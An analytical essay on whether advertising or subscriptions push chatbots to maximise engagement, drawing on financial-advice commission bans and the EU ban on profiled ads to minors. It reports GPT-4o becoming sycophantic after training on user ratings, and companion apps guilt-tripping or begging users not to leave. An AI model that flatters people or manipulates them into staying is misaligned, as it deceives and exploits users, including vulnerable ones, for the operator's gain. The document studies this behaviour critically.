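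One attempt at a before-and-after comparison for ChatGPT comes from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which looked back at its clients' data after OpenAI announced ads in January. In *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, the agency reports that the visibility of brands in ChatGPT's answers began to change on 1 December, and calls this a "smoking gun".

The evidence doesn't support such a strong phrase. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, that December, and new models change which brands a chatbot mentions for many reasons. The agency's clients are also not a random sample of brands. Even if the change before the announcement was real, advertising may not have caused it. Models can also change noticeably without a new name. Maier and colleagues got far fewer sponsored recommendations from GPT-4o than Wu and colleagues had, and suspect that OpenAI had adjusted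 the model in the meantime.

The gradual launch of ads, which reached Britain a little before most of Europe, offered a better opportunity. Researchers could have sent the same questions from several countries every week and checked whether the answers changed when ads arrived. If the share of answers recommending a product rose from 20% to 26% in Britain after the launch, but also rose from 20% to 25% in Germany, which still had no ads, the launch could account for only one percentage point of the British increase.

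This comparison would detect a company that adjusts answers only where it sells ads. It would miss the effect of training if users in both countries get the same model, because a model trained to earn more from Americans would also recommend more products to Germans who see no ads. In the example, advertising could have caused all of the German increase. Comparing ChatGPT with an ad-free chatbot such as Claude would help a little, but the two differ in many other ways.

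Outsiders therefore can't settle the question just by prompting chatbots. A law could leave advertising itself alone and still require companies to record whether clicks, purchases or advertising income affected their training scores or which model they released, and to show those records to a regulator.

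## Do subscriptions remove the incentive to maximise use?

A company that sells only subscriptions has no advertising income that it could train its chatbot to increase. According to Goutbeek, it also has a reason to keep conversations short, because each prompt adds to its computing costs while the fee stays the same. The ideal customer therefore gets "maximum value from minimal use". Parmy Olson made a similar argument in a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished in June 2025, calling the subscription model "healthy for our wellbeing".

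Each message costs a subscription company money, but the company also needs people to renew. They may renew because the chatbot is useful, or because using it has become a habit or it flatters them and feels like a friend.

### The value of one more message

If a company lives on advertising, one more message is worth

r − c

where r is the advertising income the message brings in and c is the cost of computing the answer. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent and advertisers pay $3 per click. If one shopping question in 200 leads to a click, each question earns 1.5 cents and the company gains half a cent. If idle chat leads to a click only once in 2,000 messages, each message earns 0.15 cents and the company loses 0.85 cents.

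With a flat monthly fee, one more message is worth

P × Δ − c

where P is the price and Δ is the rise in the chance that the user renews. At 1 cent each, 100 extra messages cost the company $1. On a $20 plan, they pay for themselves if they raise the chance of next month's renewal by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $20 is $1.

Whether subscriptions remove the incentive depends on the user. Someone who opened the chatbot twice last month may be about to cancel. If a daily habit raises their chance of renewing a $20 subscription from 60% to 80%, that habit is worth $4 to the company. For someone already 98% likely to renew, more use can raise the chance by at most two points, worth 40 cents, so the company would rather this person sent fewer messages. Goutbeek's description therefore fits the heaviest users well, but a flat fee also rewards a company for turning occasional users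 into regular ones.

The threshold falls if the company also counts revenue from later months. If a subscriber who renews next month then has a 90% chance of staying each month, that renewal brings in ten monthly fees on average. At $20 a month, less $5 for computing, the renewal is worth $150, so the 100 messages cover their cost if they raise the chance of renewal by 0.7 percentage points. OpenAI's new main metric, time-discounted revenue, includes these later months. The company has reason to care about them, since its "subscriber defection rate remains a challenge", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

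People can also renew without getting much value. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes a *New York Times* article about Ayrin, who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March she barely used ChatGPT, but she kept paying $200 a month. Financially, she was close to an ideal customer for OpenAI because she cost almost nothing to serve.

Both revenue models reward a company for bringing people back, since a company funded by advertising also loses revenue when people leave and stop clicking on ads. But during a visit, some messages bring in extra advertising revenue, whereas a flat fee stays the same however many messages a person sends.

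OpenAI described its goals in similar terms half a year before it began to sell ads. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Counting return visits is probably less harmful than counting minutes, but it doesn't distinguish a user who found the chatbot helpful from one who depends on it.

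### Charging by volume and charging employers

Usage-based pricing removes the disincentive that Goutbeek relies on. If a company charges 3 cents for a message that costs it 1 cent, it makes 2 cents on each one, whether the user is choosing a washing machine or talking about the weather. This rewards long conversations more directly than advertising does. Companion apps that sell extra messages work this way, and so do flat-fee plans once a subscriber reaches the limit and can buy more capacity.

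Businesses that pay by volume can more easily resist efforts to maximise their use, because they see an itemised bill, can compare it with the work they got done and can switch to another supplier.

Other businesses pay a flat fee for each employee's account. Suppose a firm pays $25 a month for each of 1,000 accounts, but only 200 employees use theirs. If a manager noticed and cancelled the other 800, the supplier would lose $20,000 a month. So the supplier still wants employees to use the product, but it gains little from making them emotionally attached, because they don't decide whether to renew.

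OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* covers subscriptions, business customers and advertising together, and summarises them with the phrase "Adoption drives revenue". This is broadly true of all three, although a subscriber on a flat fee can use the product so much that serving them costs the company more than they pay.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

The best-documented case of user approval making a chatbot worse involved ChatGPT when it carried no ads. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

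OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. It added user ratings as a signal for the update of 25 April 2025. It believes that this addition, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

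The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could have caught this before the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In a test with real users, one candidate, known internally as HH, did best. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt wrong and was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI relied on the results of the user test. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

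OpenAI changed the model's written instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. That version, GG, had the same problem, since Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to its expert testers and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. None of these changes required OpenAI to earn money differently, which supports the case for technical rules.

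The commercial pressure soon returned. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and recognised mental-health problems better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

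In December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so that employees could improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). He also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). In his memo he asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean more engagement, even if it makes ChatGPT more sycophantic. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, because user signals also include complaints.

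These events are strong evidence that a company can try to increase return visits without selling ads, but weaker evidence about subscriptions, because most ChatGPT users paid nothing and OpenAI had other reasons to want more of them. A growing audience impresses investors and would be valuable if the company sold ads later. OpenAI had no ads in 2025, but it had hardly ruled them out. Olson noted in TechCentral that Altman had just hired Fidji Simo, who had turned the delivery app Instacart into "an advertising powerhouse".

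Research from the same period gives some support to Goutbeek's point about heavy users. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects well-being by analysing a survey of more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. But if it did, a flat fee would give OpenAI a financial reason to protect these users, since they also cost the most to serve. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, which fits both explanations.

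### Chai's experiment with longer conversations

Some companies have trained for engagement on purpose. In 2023, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They left the chatbot unchanged and trained a second, smaller model to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the user saw the one the smaller model scored highest.

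The researchers needed no human raters because they counted a reply as a failure if the user stopped writing after it. They also tried a second signal, which counted a reply as a success if the user did not press the button to request another reply. They trained one scoring model on each signal and a third on both. Over thirty days, they compared chatbots using these models with the plain chatbot, giving each version to a separate group of new users.

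Rewarding longer conversations made them 23.6% longer but raised the share of users still active on day 30 by only 12.1%. Rewarding replies that users didn't want to replace barely lengthened conversations but raised that share by 24.7%. So the replies that prolonged a conversation were not always the ones that brought people back a month later.

A hypothetical company can show how the choice between these targets depends on revenue. Suppose that 100 customers would have stayed with the plain chatbot and that each would have sent 500 messages a month. Each message costs 1 cent, including all four candidates, and the number of messages rises in line with the length of conversations. The company earns either $20 per customer or 1.5 cents in advertising per message. Chai's results would then give these monthly profits:

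| What the scoring model rewards | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention | Profit with a flat fee | Profit with ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% | $1,549 | $346 |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% | $1,848 | $323 |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | $1,845 | $380 |

If the company had to choose a single signal, advertising would favour longer conversations, while a flat fee would clearly favour replies that satisfy the user. This is the experiment's best support for Goutbeek's claim. But the combined target is the most profitable with ads and practically tied for first with a flat fee, so both kinds of company might well choose it, which would make conversations about 17% longer.

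The difference between $1,848 and $1,845 is too small to mean anything, since each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Coming back on day 30 is also not the same as paying for another month.

Chai pursued engagement despite the computing costs. It generated four replies for every one it sent, and found that generating sixteen would lengthen conversations further. It stayed with four partly because of the cost and partly because users leave sooner when they have to wait. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

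### Companions that won't let people leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps react when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, it wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret.

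| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carries ads | Sells premium add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The researchers' average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Both figures are percentages of goodbyes, and users said goodbye in only 12–23% of conversations in the three sets that the researchers examined separately. Some of the clinginess may also come from role-play, because the researchers talked to popular fictional characters on several apps.

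Replika and Character.AI carried no ads, but more than a quarter of their replies were manipulative. Chai carried ads and had published a paper on how to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that sold add-ons.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 people, those who got a friendly goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages before leaving. Those who were told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing sent 3.60, and those who were told that it existed solely for them and were begged to stay sent 0.93. People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, everyone who got the teaser was curious to hear more. Of those who got the plea, 54% replied politely and 21% pushed back.

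In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 43 after the teaser and 70 after the plea.

A subscription company should therefore avoid pleading. The plea brings in 0.7 extra messages, which would earn the hypothetical advertising company about a third of a cent. If it made one more subscriber in a hundred cancel a $20 plan, the subscription company would lose an average of 20 cents per subscriber. The teaser is more tempting. Its 3.4 extra messages earn the advertising company 1.7 cents and cost the subscription company 3.4 cents. The subscription company would recover that cost if the chance of renewal rose by just 0.17 percentage points. Subscriptions may thus discourage the crudest manipulation but leave subtler manipulation profitable.

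Real users of companion apps may react differently from people who have read two lines of a stranger's chat. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find the plea touching, or feel too guilty to cancel.

A company can profit from users' emotional dependence without advertisers, by charging for access to the relationship. Replika once used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their AI companions. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

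De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the companies instructed the apps to cling to users, trained them for engagement or never noticed the behaviour. About a third of the manipulative replies were emotional pleas or attempts to restrain the user. These two types put people off most in the experiment, so if the companies were deliberately maximising income, they were not doing it very well.

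### What can be compared

In the audit, the three apps with ads manipulated users in 43% of goodbyes on average, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI. Five apps are too few to show that advertising explains the gap. Picking three of the five at random and labelling them "with ads" would produce a gap at least as large in three of the ten possible combinations. Collecting more replies from each app wouldn't help, because the revenue model differs only between apps.

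According to TechCentral, Chai's users averaged 72 minutes a day in September 2024, when the app was showing them pop-up ads. Character.AI's users average 93 minutes. These figures come from different sources, so they don't show whether subscriptions or advertising leads people to spend more time on an app.

The revenue models are also mixed. All five commercial apps sell add-ons, so the audit compares add-ons alone with add-ons plus ads. It includes no app that relies on a simple flat fee. Flourish, the one app with neither add-ons nor ads, was built for well-being, which alone could explain its good result. Companies also choose how to earn money partly based on their audience. An app for teenagers without credit cards will probably carry ads and may offer more dramatic characters.

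A company could run a much better test. One team would tune a chatbot for subscription renewals, and another would tune the same chatbot for advertising income. The company would then randomly assign new users to the two versions and, after six months, compare how each responds when a user says goodbye. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Comparing ChatGPT's plans with and without ads can't show how subscriptions affect the chatbot's behaviour, because users choose their own plan and people who see ads may be using the same model as people who pay to avoid them. If the model is shared, a law requiring companies to offer a paid plan without ads would also achieve less. Subscribers would avoid the ads but might still get a chatbot whose behaviour OpenAI had shaped using other people's clicks and ratings.

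## Did banning commissions change financial advice?

Until 2013, investment companies usually paid British financial advisers a commission for recommending their funds or bonds, and recovered it through the products' charges. At the start of that year, the Retail Distribution Review (RDR) ended these commissions for new investment advice, so advisers had to charge their clients instead. The new rules didn't prescribe which products advisers should recommend, so they are a rare test of whether changing how advisers earn money can change their advice.

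The ban applied to a whole profession at once, including advisers who would have preferred to keep their commissions. But the same reform required advisers to pass harder exams and disclose their charges more clearly, so not every later change is due to the ban.

### What British advisers sold

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, hired the consultancy Europe Economics to study the ban's first two years. *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) reports that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of products that had paid little or no commission rose. In *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working*, the FCA's chief executive called the decline "very noticeable" but gave no percentage.

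The timing suggests that the ban was a major cause. Online investment platforms were also changing what people bought, but the consultants concluded that platforms could not fully explain the sudden shift around the date of the ban. Better-trained advisers might also choose cheaper products, but training would probably have changed sales more gradually.

Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but advisers' charges rose for at least some clients. The consultants could not tell whether people paid more or less in total. Suppose a fund used to cost 1.5% a year, including 0.5% for the adviser. If it now costs 1% and the adviser charges a separate 0.75%, a client with £50,000 pays £875 a year instead of £750, even though the adviser no longer has a reason to prefer that fund.

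The regulator had hoped that people would keep their products for longer after the ban, because commissions can reward advisers for moving clients needlessly from one product to another. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found little change in how long people kept products, leaving aside pensions, which a separate reform had affected. The data came from large insurers and covered only some products.

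### What replaced the commissions

Commission fell from 56% of advisers' revenue from retail investments in 2013 to 16% in 2019. It didn't disappear, partly because payments on older sales could continue. Total revenue rose by about 71% over the same period, so advisers' income from commission roughly halved while their income from other sources more than tripled.

Much of that income came from ongoing fees. On average, advisers charged 2.4% of the amount invested for the initial advice and 0.8% a year afterwards. For a £100,000 investment that keeps the same value, this comes to £2,400 at the start and another £8,000 over ten years. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice placed more than 90% of new clients in the ongoing service. The FCA worried that this had become a default and that some clients were paying for a service they didn't need. Services that charged 1% a year were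 not noticeably different from those that charged 0.5%.

The ban weakened the incentive to recommend particular products, but advisers came to depend more on clients who keep paying. Like a chatbot company with a flat subscription, an adviser profits most from a client who pays every year and rarely calls. An adviser who charges a percentage of a client's investments also loses income by advising the client to pay off a mortgage with them.

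### Who still received advice

Yorke's *ban on commissions before the fall* reports that banks and insurers cut thousands of adviser jobs in the run-up to the ban, especially among advisers serving people with small and medium-sized portfolios. Europe Economics attributed the banks' withdrawal to several causes, including wider business strategy, and found little evidence that advice had become much harder to get. Britain had about 35,000 advisers in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019.

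The number of adults who had received advice in the previous year rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million in 2020. Both figures come from after the ban, so they can't show how many people lost advice because of it.

People with modest savings were still poorly served. The average client had more than £150,000 under advice, and 40% of the firms the FCA surveyed set a formal minimum for new clients. Taking on a client cost a firm about £1,000. Most people who had no adviser but were willing to pay for one would have paid no more than £100 for advice on £10,000. Ring (2016) concluded in *The retail distribution review* that the reform had reduced commission bias but fallen short on access.

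There is much less evidence from the Netherlands, which banned commissions in 2014. The European Commission saw a clear shift in both countries away from advice by banks and insurers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Investors moved to independent advisers, used online platforms or decided for themselves. This shows that the bans changed where people got advice, but it doesn't show whether they invested better.

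### A fee that depended on the recommendation

The 2013 British ban stopped product companies from paying advisers, but advisers could still charge only those clients who followed a recommendation. Oxera, an economics consultancy, distinguishes between product bias, which arises when some products pay an adviser more than others, and sales bias, which arises when an adviser earns more by completing more sales. The ban mainly addressed product bias.

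Sales bias was a serious concern in advice on workplace pensions that guarantee an income for life. Since 2015, people who want to exchange such a pension worth more than £30,000 for a pot of money have had to take advice first. Many advisers used contingent charging, earning a fee only if the client went ahead with the transfer. An adviser who charged 2% would earn £7,000 from the transfer of a £350,000 pension.

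Between April 2015 and September 2018, advisers recommended that 69% of clients transfer out of their defined benefit (DB) pensions, although the FCA believed most would have been better off staying. Figures that the consultancy LCP obtained from the regulator show that 68% of clients transferred at firms with contingent charging and 28% at other firms (MoneyAge's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers*). Part of this gap may arise because firms with contingent charging earned nothing from clients who stayed, so they had reason to turn away people who seemed unlikely to transfer. In 2018 the FCA said its evidence did not show contingent charging to be the main cause of the problem (Ellis, *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban*).

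The FCA banned contingent charging from October 2020, with exceptions for people in serious ill health or financial difficulty. It also introduced a cheaper, shorter form of advice. Three of its economists evaluated the results (Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025), in *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*). The last column here follows from their figures:

| Year to March | People advised | Transfers | Transfers per 100 people advised |
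|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 55 |
| 2021 (ban began halfway through) | 40,701 | 25,126 | 62 |
| 2022 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 62 |
| 2023 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 58 |
| 2024 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 43 |

The number of transfers fell sharply, but at first a larger share of the people who still received advice transferred. This may be because advisers became more selective about whom they advised. The later decline is weak evidence of the ban's effect, because rising interest rates made transfers much less attractive.

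To separate the ban's effect from other influences, Bridger and colleagues compared firms that had used contingent charging with firms that had not. They estimate that the ban led about 129 firms to stop giving this advice within a year of its announcement, though another of their calculations showed no statistically significant effect. Rising insurance costs also drove firms out.

The FCA had expected the average fee for people who transferred to fall by £2,500 to £3,500. Instead, the fee for clients advised to transfer was £6,900 just before the ban and about £7,100 two years after it, a modest fall after inflation.

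Advisers also still had a reason to recommend transfers after the ban. At the average ongoing charge of 0.8%, a transferred pot of £350,000 earns the adviser £2,800 a year, while a pension that stays where it is earns them nothing. Within three years, these charges add up to more than the old £7,000 fee. Bridger and colleagues did not measure whether the advice became more suitable, because the information would have been costly for firms to collect and hard to interpret. The ban therefore probably reduced the amount of advice, but it is unclear whether the remaining advice improved.

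### An American duty to put clients first

The United States tried to change brokers' conduct without banning commissions outright. In April 2015, the Department of Labor proposed requiring brokers who advise on retirement accounts to act in their clients' interest, known as a fiduciary duty. This duty governed how brokers treated their clients, so it is closer to a technical rule for chatbots than to a revenue rule.

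*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) studied the effect of fiduciary duty on variable annuities, insurance products that invest people's savings and can pay them an income in retirement. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. The paper found that sales responded about four times as strongly to brokers' financial interests as to investors' interests.

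After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, so the high-expense annuities' share of the market fell by about two fifths. Insurers also made cheaper annuities relatively more available. Using an economic model of the market, Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off as a result.

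Other changes during that year may have contributed to the fall. Still, the result is good evidence that a duty can make a real difference even while the financial motive remains. Most of the decline came before the department issued the final rule, which a court struck down in 2018. Insurers and brokers evidently responded to the expected rule, much as British firms began to leave the pension market when the FCA announced its ban.

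A duty of this kind is easier to apply to annuities than to chatbots. An annuity's yearly expenses are a number, so a client's lawyer can ask why the broker didn't recommend a cheaper annuity. No comparable number measures how much a chatbot flatters people or makes them feel guilty about leaving.

### Why the EU stopped short of a full ban

EU law already bans advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions. *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022), published by BETTER FINANCE, a group that represents investors, used the British and Dutch bans to argue for extending the EU ban to all sales of investments to the public.

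In May 2023, the European Commission proposed banning commissions only on sales made without advice. It considered a full ban too disruptive in countries where banks and insurers sell most investments and rely on commissions to pay for advice. Germany's government and the financial industry had opposed a full ban, and the industry warned that small savers would lose access to advice. The European Parliament and the member states later rejected even this limited ban.

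### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The closest parallel to a financial adviser paid by commission is a chatbot whose owner earns a commission on what it recommends, such as the flight-booking assistants in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The British results suggest that banning such payments would reduce product bias, and Goutbeek hopes his fallback proposal would do the same.

A ban would have to work differently for AI products, however. An adviser knows which product pays more and can respond to a change in the law the same day. A model may have no information about payments, so a ban works only if the company removes the instructions or training that favour sponsors. A ban could be more effective than it was in finance, because one company can change millions of conversations at once, whereas thousands of British advisers each had to change their habits. But it could be less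 effective if the company leaves an old model in place.

Ads below an answer create less product bias than a commission if the advertiser can't influence what the answer recommends, but they can still create sales bias. Suppose a user asks whether to replace a slow laptop, and the company earns $3 for each click on an ad. If 10% of users click after the chatbot suggests a new laptop, but only 2% after it suggests adding memory, the company earns an average of 30 cents from the first answer and 6 cents from the second. It earns more from the first even if every manufacturer pays the same. A ban on paid recommendations would not remove this difference, just as the 2013 ban left contingent charging in place.

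The ban on commissions can't show whether removing advertising would make chatbots less clingy, because commissions didn't depend on attention. A British adviser earned nothing extra by keeping a client talking for another hour. The growth of ongoing fees is more relevant, since it suggests that a company barred from selling ads might put more effort into keeping subscribers.

Access may also be less of a problem for chatbots. Human advice is expensive mainly because it takes hours of work, and a firm that spends £1,000 on each new client can't serve someone who will pay only £100. A chatbot can answer a question for a cent or less, so its owner needs far less money from each user to replace lost advertising revenue.

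## The EU ban on profiled advertising to minors

The EU's restriction on online advertising is narrower than Britain's ban on investment companies paying commissions to advisers. Article 28(2) of the DSA still allows platforms to sell ads that minors will see, but bars them from using profiling to decide which minor sees which ad. The ban has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

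The best evidence of the ban's effects comes from *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), which found that TikTok showed teenage accounts few paid ads, with no consistent sign of profiling. But TikTok's feed still matched other commercial videos closely to the teenagers' interests. ChatGPT probably falls outside the ban, although the Digital Fairness Act could bring it under a similar one.

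### What Article 28(2) forbids

The ban applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all meet this definition. Small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 employees, are exempt.

The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. TikTok profiles a girl if it infers from her viewing that she might buy lipstick, but not if it shows the same lipstick ad to everyone in Germany. Some lawyers argue that the definition leaves out data that users disclose voluntarily. Solarova and colleagues disagree, because the definition concerns what a company does with data, not how it obtained them. Their reading seems right, and it matters for chatbots because their users disclose almost everything voluntarily.

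For the ban to apply, the platform must also be "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, meaning under 18. It doesn't have to collect extra personal data to find out, so a 15-year-old who gives a false date of birth may get profiled ads. If an age-estimation system finds 1,000 users who each have a 70% chance of being minors, the platform can be practically certain that hundreds of them are minors without being reasonably certain about any particular one.

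The narrowest term is "advertisement", which Article 3(r) of the DSA defines as a message that a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". If a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show a video, the video is an advertisement. A video that the company posts on its own account, or pays an influencer to make, isn't one, because TikTok isn't paid to promote it. Annabell notes in *DSA Audits* that a European Parliament committee wanted the DSA's transparency duties to cover influencer marketing, but the final text left it out. Platforms only have to give users a way to declare commercial content.

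The same definition could matter for chatbots. A company that pays a chatbot's owner for a recommendation is buying promotion, but the owner receives nothing when a company pays a marketing agency to write articles the chatbot will cite.

Article 26(3) protects adults as well. It bars platforms from showing anyone ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A platform that infers that a 40-year-old is depressed may not use that inference to show him ads for sleeping pills.

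The European Commission (2026) told the Parliament that EU audiovisual law also bars video-sharing platforms from using minors' personal data for profiling or behaviourally targeted advertising. The directive's text is narrower and covers only data that platforms collect for age checks and parental controls.

### Testing TikTok with simulated teenagers

Solarova and colleagues, most of whom work at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, created pairs of automated TikTok accounts. One account in each pair claimed to be 16 or 17 years old, the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, the same interest and a German internet connection. The researchers kept the age gap small to measure the effect of legal status rather than differences in taste between generations.

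The researchers began with four pairs of accounts, one pair each for beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. The content on the politics accounts shifted to AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes, which their software often misclassified, so they left that pair out of the analysis.

Each account spent a day searching for videos on its topic, watching them to the end, and liking and bookmarking them. For the next ten days, in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on the "For You" feed, where TikTok's recommender chooses the videos. It watched and liked whatever matched its topic and skipped the rest. The two accounts in each pair ran at the same time.

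The six remaining accounts saw 7,095 videos. An AI model examined three frames from each and found advertising in 1,346 of them, which it sorted into three categories:

- formal ads, which companies pay TikTok to show;
- disclosed ads, which carry TikTok's "paid partnership" or "promotional content" label;
- undisclosed ads, which promote something without any label.

The DSA counts only formal ads as advertisements. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's category about 90% of the time.

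To measure profiling, the researchers counted how often an ad's topic matched the account's interest. Some ads would match even without profiling, because beauty companies advertise to all kinds of people, so the researchers subtracted the share of ads on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of 148 disclosed and undisclosed ads (92%) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (6%) for the other two minors. The profiling effect is the difference, 86 percentage points.

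| Account | Videos seen | Formal ads on its topic | Profiling effect (points) | Other ads on its topic | Profiling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 1 of 21 | −24 | 136 of 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 2 of 6 | +16 | 154 of 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | None shown | – | 40 of 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 58 of 301 | +10 | 214 of 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 3 of 7 | +33 | 41 of 44 | +93 |
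| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 49 of 208 | +14 | 82 of 93 | +87 |

### Few formal ads for minors

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with Article 28(2). Their results are consistent with compliance, but minors were shown too few formal ads to establish it. Four of the 28 ads shown to minors (14%) matched the minor's interest, compared with 109 of the 515 shown to adults (21%). Even if TikTok profiled minors as much as adults, a sample of 28 ads would contain four or fewer matches about a quarter of the time.

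The 16-year-old's gaming account isn't good evidence of a violation either, although three of its seven formal ads were about gaming. The result was statistically significant in the study's own test, but that test is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives a probability of about 8% that a gap at least this large would arise by chance.

The number of ads is more informative than their topics. Formal ads made up about 1% of the videos the minors saw and 11% of those the adults saw. Article 28(2) doesn't require platforms to show minors fewer ads. TikTok may have found ads without profiling hardly worth selling, or advertisers may have excluded minors themselves. In the beauty pair, however, the 16-year-old saw 21 formal ads and the 21-year-old saw six.

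### The rest of the commercial content

Nearly nine in ten of the ads shown to the minors fell outside the legal definition. Creators had labelled only 14 of these 237 videos. Of the labelled videos, 13 matched the minor's interest, as did 204 of the 223 unlabelled ones, so TikTok's feed seems to have treated labelled and unlabelled commercial videos much alike.

The missing labels are a problem in themselves, because a teenager may take a paid endorsement for a friend's honest opinion. Auditors had found that all eight large platforms Annabell compared complied with the duty to provide a labelling tool. A platform fulfils that duty by offering the tool, even if hardly anyone uses it.

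Solarova and colleagues stress that the profiling effect in the other commercial content shown to minors was five to eight times as large as in formal ads shown to adults. One of the researchers goes further in KInIT's *The DSA's Blind Spot*, writing that TikTok "found the exact gap the rule never closed, and used it".

The data don't support that accusation. TikTok also matched the other commercial videos closely to adults' interests, even though the law lets it profile adults for formal ads. The profiling effects for minors were only 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as those for adults on the same kind of content. The more likely explanation is that a recommender that has learned to show make-up videos to a girl who likes make-up also shows her the ones with a discount code. Researchers would have to compare how closely TikTok matches commercial and ordinary videos to users' interests to tell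 whether it favours the commercial ones.

But the harm doesn't depend on TikTok's intentions. Disclosed and undisclosed ads together made up 23% of the 16-year-old's beauty feed. Solarova and colleagues cite research linking targeted content about appearance to poorer body image among teenage girls.

### How far six accounts can be trusted

The audit followed three simulated minors in one country for ten days. Each had a single interest, a new account and a desktop browser, while real teenagers have several interests, years of viewing history and usually a phone. The statistical tests treat the 148 videos in the beauty feed as independent observations, although every like influenced what TikTok showed next. More videos from the same account would not show whether another 16-year-old would see the same thing.

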